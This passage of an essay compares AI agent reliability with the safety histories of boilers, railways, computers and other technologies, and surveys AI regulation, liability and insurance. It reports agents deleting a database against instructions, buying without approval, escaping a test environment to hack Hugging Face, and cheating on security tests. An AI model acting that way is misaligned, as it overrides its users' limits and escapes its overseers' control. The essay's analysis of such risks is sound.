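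A falling hazard rate also does not prove that agents become more careful or correct their mistakes as they work. Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, which is high for some tasks and low for others. Agents fail quickly at the hard tasks, so most attempts still going after an hour are at easy ones. The average hazard rate then falls even though no individual task's rate changes. The early drop in the bathtub curve can have the same cause. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length.

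If horizons keep growing at the same rate, agents could still become highly reliable on long tasks fairly soon. In the constant-hazard model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. At 129 days per doubling, an agent would be able to complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time about two years after one could complete them half the time. With a k of 0.7, the gap would be about three years. Both estimates assume that the shape of the curve stays the same and that progress on METR's tasks carries over to other work.

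### Results from real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Real jobs often depend on knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's software, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using figures OpenAI and Google had published about how their staff use AI. He compared these with horizons he extrapolated from METR's results for models of similar ability. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

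By these figures, agents at OpenAI fail at about one in five tasks that would take a person 16 minutes. This is probably the closest available estimate of a failure rate for agents in ordinary work. The data come from technical staff at an AI company, who may give agents unusually difficult jobs, and part of the 33-fold difference could come from Naam's extrapolation. The rate also reflects only whether the work succeeded. Most failures of this kind just waste time, much like a failed tube in ENIAC.

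Some failures have caused harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's approval. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law. On 26 September 2026 Axios reported that top AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The Princeton tests left out deliberate attacks, so they could not be used to predict how many such incidents would occur.

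### Why incident counts give no failure rate

Like a death toll without exposure, a count of incidents gives no failure rate. The same is true of the databases in which researchers collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from news stories. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = tasks attempted × chance of a harmful failure × share of failures reported

An incident database records only the number of reported harms, which depends on how many tasks agents attempt, how often they cause harm, and what share of those harms people report. Suppose that in one year agents attempt 10 million tasks and cause harm in 1 of every 10,000, and people report 5% of the cases. The next year agents attempt 100 million tasks and cause harm in 1 of every 50,000, and people report 10%. Reports would rise from 50 to 200, even though the rate of harm per task fell by 80%.

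| | Tasks | Harmful failures | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 1,000 | 50 |
| Year 2 | 100 million | 2,000 | 200 |

The number of reports has quadrupled, although the failure rate has fallen by 80%. Reports could also fall while agents became more dangerous, if journalists lost interest in ordinary failures.

People probably report only a small share of failures, and that share varies by type of failure. A company will notice if a database disappears, but it may not notice a wrong figure in a long report for months, and it has little reason to publicise the error when it does. Hospitals reported very few of their problems with medical devices before the law required it. Incident databases still show what kinds of failure occur, as the Board of Trade's reports did for boilers and railways.

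Even if AI companies published their usage, it would be unclear what to count. One agent may answer a question in seconds while another works on a program for days, and a failure rate per task would give both equal weight. A rate per hour that a human would need to do the same work would allow fairer comparisons, but someone would have to estimate those hours for each task. The companies are in the best position to do this because they already keep records of what their agents do. OpenAI and Google have shown that they can estimate success rates for their own staff's work, but calculating a failure rate for the public's use of agents would also require counting the harm.

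## What made the earlier technologies safer, and how long it took

Most of the technologies in the earlier sections became safer, but some took decades and others only a few years. The lag is the number of years from when a technology comes into wide use until a lasting fall in its death or failure rate. It can include the time needed to learn what causes the failures, devise a remedy, and get people to adopt it.

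### Dates and lags

| Case | First wide use | Worst accident or peak | Cause understood | Remedy available | Remedy compelled or general | Lasting fall in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboat boilers | 1816 | 1865 | 1836 | 1836 | 1852 | 1853 |
| British factory boilers | 1800 | 1860s | 1855 | 1855 | Not compelled by 1895 | 1870 |
| American factory boilers | 1866 | 1905 | 1905 | 1915 | 1920s | Not measured |
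| Railway axles | 1830 | 1842 | 1843 | 1843 | After 1884 | Not measured |
| British signals and brakes | 1830 | 1889 | 1840 | 1856 (interlocking), 1872 (automatic brake) | 1889 | 1870s |
| American couplers | 1840s | 1893 | At once | 1887 | 1900 | 1901 |
| Computer parts | 1946 | None | At once | Late 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |
| Therac-25 | 1983 | 1985–87 | 1986 | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |
| Internet congestion | 1983 | 1986 | 1987 | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 |
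| False internet routes | 1990s | 1997 | 1997 | 2012 | 2024 (half of routes) | Not yet |

Subtracting these dates gives the delays in years:

| Case | Learning the cause | Devising a remedy | Adopting it | First use to lasting fall | Longer: learning or adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboat boilers | 20 | 0 | 16 | 37 | Learning |
| British factory boilers | 55 | 0 | Over 40 | 70 | Probably learning |
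| American factory boilers | 39 | 10 | About 10 | Unknown | Learning |
| Railway axles | 13 | 0 | Over 40 | Unknown | Adoption |
| British signals and brakes | 10 | 16–32 | 17–33 | About 40 | Adoption |
| American couplers | 0 | About 40 | 13 | About 55 | Adoption |
| Computer parts | 0 | About 12 | About 5 | About 15 | Adoption |
| Therac-25 | 3 | 1 | Under 1 | 4 | Learning |
| Internet congestion | 4 | Under 1 | 1 | 5 | Learning |
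| False internet routes | About 3 | 15 | Over 12 | Not yet | Adoption |

For all three kinds of boiler, learning how to make them safer took longer than adopting what was learned, and explosions often destroyed the evidence. On the railways, adoption was the slower step. Anyone could see why a man standing between two freight cars got crushed, but it took about 40 years to produce a coupler that the industry would accept as its standard.

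Many of the dates are matters of judgement, especially those for first wide use. The steamboat death rate was already falling in the 1830s, and counting that as the lasting fall would shorten the lag from 37 years to about 20. Janney patented his coupler in 1873, and starting from that date lengthens the wait for adoption from 13 years to 27. The 1843 date for axles is the year of Rankine's explanation, but Wöhler did not measure safe stresses until the 1850s and 1860s. British factory boilers are the hardest case, because deaths began falling around 1870, when inspection was still voluntary.

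### Remedies that waited

British railways left a good record of the accidents that happened while known remedies were delayed. In 1873 the MP Henry Selwin-Ibbetson summarised the inspectors' findings for the House of Commons, according to Hansard's *Railway Accidents Resolution*. Of the 502 train accidents they had investigated over the previous three years, the inspectors attributed 155 to a lack of interlocking, 130 to the lack of a block system and 29 to weak brakes. Together these make up 63% of the accidents, or somewhat less if the inspectors listed some under two headings.

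Selwin-Ibbetson also compared six large companies that had not generally adopted the block system with five that had. In 1870 the first group had 10 collisions for every 1,000 miles of line and the second had about 2. By 1872 the figures were 15 and 6. Some companies ran many more trains over each mile of line, so heavier traffic may explain part of the difference.

The main objection was cost, but some railway directors also resented being told what to do by army engineers. Edward Watkin of the South Eastern complained of their "insolent interference", although his own company used the block system. The Midland's manager said his company had resisted interlocking until the Board of Trade made it a condition of opening a new line.

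### What brought the rates down

**Scientific understanding** mattered most in ending the internet's congestion collapse, where Jacobson's fix followed directly from his explanation of the fault. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may also have done more for steamboat safety than federal rules did. The timing can't settle which did more, because the research reached most engineers only three years before the 1852 Act. Understanding alone did not protect American brakemen, who kept dying for decades even though everyone knew how coupling killed them.

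The automatic coupler is the best example of a redesign that removes a hazard. But the steamboat death rate fell by more after 1852 than the coupling death rate did, even though steamboats kept using riveted high-pressure boilers.

Accident statistics and public inquiries helped where someone could use them to press for change. The ICC's first figures strengthened the case for the Safety Appliance Act. In Britain, railway directors told Selwin-Ibbetson that a parliamentary debate in 1871 had helped board members who wanted the block system. The evidence that reporting helped is weaker for factory boilers. Thirteen years after Parliament made it compulsory to report explosions, the minister James Bryce said that about one boiler in 2,000 still exploded each year, the same rate as in 1871 (Hansard). But he was guessing at the number of boilers, and fuller reporting may have hidden an improvement.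 His figures imply 75 to 100 explosions a year, compared with about 39 recorded in the mid-1880s.

The best evidence that liability and insurance improved safety comes from American industry after 1910. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed laws that made employers pay injured workers a fixed rate without proof of fault. Aldrich reports that deaths in the steel industry fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, and injuries fell by 73%. But he finds that the laws had little effect on small firms, which paid roughly the same premium whatever their accident record. British railways were also slow to adopt the block system, despite the compensation they paid. In 1871 Selwin-Ibbetson's six companies paid about £50 in accident compensation for each mile of line, while the five with the block system paid £14.

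Legal compulsion worked best on steamboats, even if the estimate of how many explosions the 1852 Act prevented is too high. It also forced changes on reluctant railway companies, such as the one at Armagh. But British factory boilers are evidence that compulsion is not always necessary.

The largest measured improvement came when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Electric power also made factories safer, according to Aldrich, by improving lighting and reducing the dangers of transmitting power from a central engine. But a new technology can also make an older one more dangerous, as happened after the mid-1950s when American railroads faced competition from cars and trucks.

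These cases suggest that the need to compel people to adopt a remedy depends partly on who benefits from it. Computer owners gained directly from better parts, and internet users from better congestion control, so both improvements spread without a law. Where a workable remedy already exists, compulsion is more useful if the benefit depends on what others do or goes mostly to them, as with air brakes on freight trains and route checks on the internet.

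### Rules that failed

Several laws did little because they gave officials too little power or addressed the wrong problem. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade. Invention & Technology calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. The federal Act of 1838, the requirement for fusible alloys and the order for automatic train control also achieved little. Aldrich thinks most federal rules for locomotives and freight cars after 1900 were modestly useful, but had a small combined effect because they dealt with minor risks.

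A rule can also do more harm than good by restricting a useful technology. The best-known example is Britain's requirement that someone carry a red flag in front of vehicles on the road.

### The Red Flag Acts, 1861–1896

By 1860 British farmers and hauliers were beginning to use traction engines, heavy steam vehicles that could pull loads along a road or power a plough. The Locomotive Act 1861 limited them to 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns. It also let the Home Secretary issue orders restricting them in districts where they caused danger or inconvenience. These orders increasingly kept engines off the roads by day, so that a ploughing engine could not drive from one field to another (Agnew). The Home Secretary, George Grey, said the permitted hours generally ran from 10 or 11 at night to 6 or 7 in the morning (Hansard).

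In 1865 Parliament replaced his power with rules for every engine. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people with horses and signal the driver to stop if necessary. The speed limits fell to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns. Towns could still restrict the hours of use, and several soon did.

Parliament dropped the flag in 1878. The minister in charge said it "did more harm than good", and another MP joked that the flagman's duty was "to frighten the horses first and render assistance afterwards" (Hansard). The walking attendant and the low speed limits remained until 1896, when a new Act exempted vehicles under three tons and let them travel at up to 14 mph.

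In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey calls the Acts a "spectacular regulatory miscalculation". Lawmakers had written the rules for engines of up to 14 tons, but the same rules later applied to cars weighing about one ton. He says the speed limits had no scientific basis, and that better brakes, lights and horns could have reduced the danger at less cost. He also repeats the claim that a delay of three decades cost Britain its early lead in cars, though he does not try to prove it. (He dates the end of the flag to 1896. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) corrects the related belief that the London to Brighton run that November celebrated the end of the Red Flag Act.)

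The Acts delayed cars for much less than three decades, because practical cars didn't exist for most of that time. The Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963) dates the first motor vehicle on British roads to 1888 and says the Acts held cars back "for a few years". Eight years could still matter to a new industry, but the dates alone don't show that the Acts caused Britain to fall behind.

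The 1865 Act can also reasonably be defended, because its sponsors meant it to relax the law. The Earl of Hardwicke told the House of Lords that the Home Secretary's orders had almost stopped a valuable form of transport (Hansard's *Second Reading*). Many of the bill's supporters spoke in the debates for farmers who wanted to use the engines, although Lindsey cites a newspaper article that attributes the Act to lobbying by railways and carriage operators.

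Road engines were also dangerous. Grey mentioned fatal accidents, and an engine could be nine feet wide on a twelve-foot lane. Parliament preserved people's right to sue for damages and made the law temporary, renewing it from year to year. The Act evidently did not stop people from using road engines, since by 1873 farmers and others were using them so much that one MP wanted a clear and permanent law (Hansard).

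The speed limits are harder to defend. One MP objected in 1865 that slower engines would obstruct traffic more, and the Earl of Caithness said he had driven 160 miles in Scotland without frightening a horse. Without accident rates for road engines, we can't tell whether the rules saved any lives. Their clearest fault is that they treated light vehicles like heavy engines until Parliament changed them, eight years after the first car arrived.

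### Regulation before mass casualties

The boiler and railway laws mostly followed deaths, but regulators of civil nuclear power in the United States planned for a disaster before one had happened. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors only with a federal licence. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a severe accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up that December.

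The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial reactor, caused no immediate deaths. The Chernobyl disaster happened in 1986, 32 years after the American Act but under Soviet regulation. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a United Nations-backed estimate put eventual deaths among the most exposed people at up to 4,000.

So regulation doesn't always come "only after deaths." But the nuclear case was unusual, because the atomic bombs of 1945 had already shown how deadly the underlying science could be, and the government controlled the technology before companies could sell it. The low death toll also doesn't show how much of the safety came from regulation, or whether the rules were worth their cost.

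Congress regulated commercial aviation before mass air travel began, but after many airmail pilots had died. It passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when American airlines carried fewer than 10,000 passengers a year.

### What ten cases cannot prove

These cases can't show how often dangerous technologies become safe, because they aren't a random sample. The table omits hydrogen passenger airships, which operators gave up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. The cases also overlap, since three of the ten concern boilers and three concern railways.

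The table gives a date for a lasting fall in seven cases, which is too few to prove much. Even if these were seven independent technologies chosen at random, and all had become safer, the 95% upper bound on the share of technologies that never become safer would be 35%, the solution of (1 − p)⁷ = 0.05.

Maynard draws on a larger collection, two European Environment Agency reports with more than thirty histories of how people missed, heeded or exaggerated early warnings about technologies. But the agency was looking for lessons about warnings, so its cases are not a random sample either.

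The ten cases also can't show how much each cause contributed. Steamboats, for example, underwent several changes at about the same time. A firmer estimate would require comparing many similar places that adopted such changes at different times.

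## Arguments for and against expecting AI to follow the same path

The earlier cases can't show whether AI will become safer, so people who expect it to must base their arguments on what AI is like and who controls it. Some think users will adopt it slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and others think its makers can fix its faults through better engineering. Their critics point to technologies that stayed dangerous, or to ways AI differs from a boiler or a train.

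### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the study of agents' reliability, make the first argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, meaning that it may transform society, but over decades and under human control.

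Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods because complex models are harder to test. A more complex tool, which the medical-records company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

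Driverless cars are a good example for the argument. An AI program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely let them practise on a large scale until they drove well. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the market rewarded caution, since Waymo has outlasted Uber's and Cruise's more aggressive programmes.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media developed differently. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do. Social media companies had less reason to make their products safe, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Railway history supports this distinction. Parliament acted within months of the Armagh disaster, but Congress required safer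 couplers only after brakemen had been dying one at a time for decades.

### Huang's engineering argument

Jensen Huang made the second argument in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026. Huang resigned in November, as NVIDIA announced, but *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reports that he has since been reinstated. In the interview, they discussed a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

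According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, Huang saw two engineering problems: testers had to isolate agents properly, and developers had to tell the software which ways of reaching its goal were off limits. He said that companies should not release products they can't control, and that labs should shut down if they can't contain their experiments. He also said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the labs' balance to reverse.

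Klein objected that the labs might not slow down voluntarily. More than 1,300 of their employees had signed a letter saying that competition kept any one company from slowing down. Huang replied that nobody was forcing the labs to release untested products. But American railroads were also free to fit air brakes to freight cars in the 1880s, and most waited because the benefit depended on what other companies did.

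Huang also compared AI with cars, which became safer as they developed, and said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of hypothetical harm (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). The history of cars only partly supports him. The American traffic death rate fell by about 77%, from about 24 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, when Congress passed the first national safety law for cars. After the law, the rate fell by about another 77%, to 1.26 in 2023.

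Nvidia benefits financially from fast AI development because it sells the chips, and it also has a stake in safety equipment. Days after the interview, it launched a platform that confines agents to isolated environments and stops any that try to leave. An Nvidia executive said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face hack. Huang may still be right despite these interests, since boiler insurers also sold the inspections they recommended. But only a test against agents that try hard to escape would show whether the platform works as well as Nvidia says.

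### Asbestos, leaded petrol and airships

The risk scientist Andrew Maynard examines Huang's claim using the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports of 2001 and 2013. According to the collection he published in September, the reports support Huang in some places, challenge him in others and sometimes don't apply to AI. The AI model Claude did much of the writing and Maynard reviewed it, so its conclusions are not necessarily his own. Writing for himself in *Jensen Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's CEO reveals a very human vulnerability*, Maynard (2026) warns against taking too narrow a view of AI's risks. He is concerned about "orphan risks", which are easy to neglect because they don't fit the usual ways of managing risk.

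Two of the agency's cases show the harm such neglect can cause. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. Leaded petrol killed several American refinery workers in 1924, but the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Both products worked reliably. Asbestos resisted fire and lead stopped engines from knocking, so improving their performance would not have made them safer. The harm to the public was slow and hard to trace, as it may be if AI gives millions of people slightly bad advice.

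These cases don't show that every warning is right. The agency's 2013 report examined 88 supposed false alarms and classified only four as real false alarms, but warnings that people quickly forgot probably didn't make the list.

In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, says that commercial pressure is pushing companies to release AI tools they haven't tested rigorously enough, and that a sudden, Hindenburg-style disaster is "very plausible". His examples include a deadly software update for driverless cars and an AI-powered hack that grounds the world's airlines. Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes him as saying that the Hindenburg disaster made the airship "a dead technology from that point on".

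An AI disaster might not lead people to abandon the technology. Britain gave up airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, but Germany continued. The *Hindenburg* disaster in 1937 killed fewer people, 36, but by then airships faced competition from aeroplanes, which began carrying passengers across the Atlantic two years later. AI has no obvious replacement, so people might keep using it after a disaster, as they kept using steamboats after the *Sultana* exploded.

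A list of technologies that became safe is also misleading, because it leaves out the failures and so makes engineering seem to succeed more often than it does. Engineers did not make hydrogen passenger airships, asbestos or leaded petrol safe. Operators gave up the airships, and many countries banned the other two.

### When makers know about a hazard

Huang's argument assumes that companies will fix the faults they find. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reply that in disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people inside the organisations knew about the hazards but did not act on them. They think the established science of safety applies to AI but requires changes to incentives and management as well as to models.

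*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how people break a safety norm, see nothing go wrong, and gradually come to regard the breach as normal. Before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. Solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the risk per flight, so NASA's managers can't have got their confidence in a risk of about 1 in 100,000 from the flight record.

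Barkett and colleagues see a similar problem in AI companies that write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. They compare this with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf before two of the aircraft crashed. However, they chose cases that ended in disaster, which can show how such arrangements fail but not how often. Boeing and its regulator had worked together for decades with generally good results.

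### A catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn

The average steamboat explosion killed about 12 people, and the survivors could learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for disasters that could end humanity. Some AI researchers put AI in this category. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Stuart Russell's warning that competition between AI companies could lead to human extinction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

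A falling hazard rate is less reassuring when the disaster is irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% in the first year and that engineers cut it by a tenth every year after that. The chance that it ever happens is still about 9.5%, and more than half of that risk falls in the first seven years. Later generations benefited from safer boilers however many people the early ones had killed, but they would benefit from safer AI only if the catastrophe didn't happen first.

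Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called fears about AI a "distraction" not grounded in science (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). When Klein mentioned that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI destroys society at 10%, Huang recalled Hinton's mistaken advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton's bad forecast about jobs is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, but Huang is right that nobody has measured the 10%.

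Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether it is zero and that research could help find out. They also expect dangerous systems to fail in minor jobs first. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they trust it with anything important. A system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for.

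The Hugging Face hack weakens part of this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from using AI, not developing it, but these agents harmed another company while they were still being tested. However, the incident also fits their prediction that small failures will give people a chance to learn before anything worse happens.

### Faster change than accidents can teach

Five differences between AI and the older technologies come up repeatedly in this debate, and one is speed. The length of task that agents can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every 129 days. Dealing with the first accidents took four years in the shortest of the earlier cases, the Therac-25. If that doubling rate continued, the task length would double about 11 times in four years, growing from one hour to more than 2,000 hours.

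Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new methods can appear overnight but people take years to change how they work. They cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the technology accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old and don't measure how often people let AI act without supervision.

A company can also fix software much faster than a railway could refit its carriages. Rules can keep up with new technology if they specify results instead of designs. Britain's brake rules of 1889 required brakes to apply themselves if a train separated, whatever the mechanism. A rule that an AI agent must not be able to leave its test environment could likewise apply to models that don't exist yet.

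### One model, millions of users

Two neighbouring factories might have had boilers from different makers, but millions of people use the same few AI models. A flaw in one model can therefore cause many failures at once. It also makes a good record less informative. If n uses of a model all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent uses. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million uses are worth about 100. Further use hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. As a rough guide, the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3% after a million uses without a failure, instead of 3 in a million.

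The counterargument is that one repair can also protect everyone. Jacobson's fix for internet congestion spread quickly because a few suppliers could distribute it. And a company can release an update to 1% of its users first, so that an obvious fault affects few people.

Neither gradual release nor quick withdrawal fully protects users from faulty software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. A gradual release would have limited the failure, but might not reveal a flaw that appears only under rare conditions.

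### Failures without an explanation

Investigators can examine a broken axle and see where the crack began, but they usually can't identify the part of a neural network that caused a mistake. If developers retrain a model to stop one failure, they may not know whether they have removed the underlying cause or only stopped that particular failure.

But investigators can often find the cause outside the network. They traced the sepsis tool's failure to the data its developers had chosen. Kroll and colleagues describe another medical system, which chose patients for extra care using their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. American health services spend less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. Researchers could explain and correct this error without knowing how the model worked internally.

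Engineers have made machines safer without fully understanding them, as when inspectors tested steamboat boilers with cold water. But such a test has to cover the conditions that matter, which is much harder for an AI model that people use for almost anything than for a boiler that only has to hold pressure.

### Attackers who adapt

Criminals using AI look for ways around each fix, a problem railway engineers didn't face when they repaired signals that had failed because of ice. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the model has no way to distinguish them. They recommend putting the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and in laboratories that screen orders for dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI to find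 flaws before attackers do, as Google has done by testing widely used software with language models.

This is a good reply for companies that can repair their own systems quickly, but a weaker one where repairs depend on thousands of separate organisations, as they do with false routes on the internet.

AI agents can also exploit weaknesses without any human attacker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out by combining several security flaws. Williams also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat on security tasks. Engineers testing boilers did not have to guard against this, because a boiler cannot try to cheat on a test.

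### AI that does safety research

The fifth difference is that AI can help researchers find faults, write tests and monitor other models, so it could become safer sooner than the earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI makes deception easier to detect as well as easier to carry out, and that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals.

How much this helps depends on the work that AI can't speed up. If AI does a share f of safety research k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

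1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, the job goes 5.3 times as fast. The rest of the work may include waiting for results from ordinary use or for people to check the AI's conclusions.

AI also speeds up the work of making models more capable, so safety research could accelerate and still fall behind. Tests may also be less reliable if the model doing the checking makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Much depends on whether the labs shift their effort towards testing, as Huang expects.

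### Inspectors, insurers and liability in December 2026

Most of the institutions that grew up around boilers and railways now have some kind of counterpart for AI, but these counterparts are all new or incomplete.

| Earlier institution | Nearest counterpart for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | European Commission | Pre-release testing is largely exempt |
| Public inquiry | Companies' reports on their own incidents | Little independent investigation |
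| Compulsory accident reports | EU and state laws | Many near misses don't count |
| Boiler code | EU code of practice | No agreed limit on failures |
| Boiler insurer | A few specialist insurers | Little data on losses |
| Employers' liability law | EU product liability law | Excludes most business losses |

**Inspection.** The European Commission has the strongest powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's Board of Trade had no comparable power over existing railways before 1889. But the Act excludes most research and testing before a product's release, and the Hugging Face hack began in a test.

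In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. It would fine a company at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule.

The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice allows up to 5 days to report a serious security breach and 10 to report a death. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

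California requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, although they must also report some kinds of deception by a model. Britain's 1882 law, by contrast, covered boiler explosions even if they hurt nobody. Neither the EU nor California makes companies publish how many tasks their AI agents attempt, so the reports can't provide a failure rate.

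**Inquiries and audits.** OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face hack. Barkett and colleagues want an independent investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines aircraft accidents and publishes its findings in full. They also want outside auditors whose access and funding don't depend on the companies they examine. Huang has backed outside auditors, as did the lab employees in their letter. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly independent audits, but the law that replaced it doesn't require them.

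**Technical standards.** The EU's code of practice calls for companies to assess severe risks and decide in advance which ones are acceptable, but companies set many of the limits themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, and a company can meet it without showing how often its models fail. Neither contains anything like the 110 psi limit in the 1852 steamboat law, partly because people have not agreed on what to measure.

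**Liability.** A new EU directive on defective products applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses or the loss of business data. If an AI agent deleted a company's database, the company would have to rely on its contract or other law. In the United States, a Senate bill from September 2025 would also treat AI systems as products.

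**Insurance.** The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, closely resembles the early boiler insurers. It tests AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance for those that pass. Other insurers are pulling back. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that use these clauses have little reason to inspect their customers' AI. Those that do cover AI have few past claims to help them set prices, and they must allow for the risk that a single flaw leads to claims from many customers at once.
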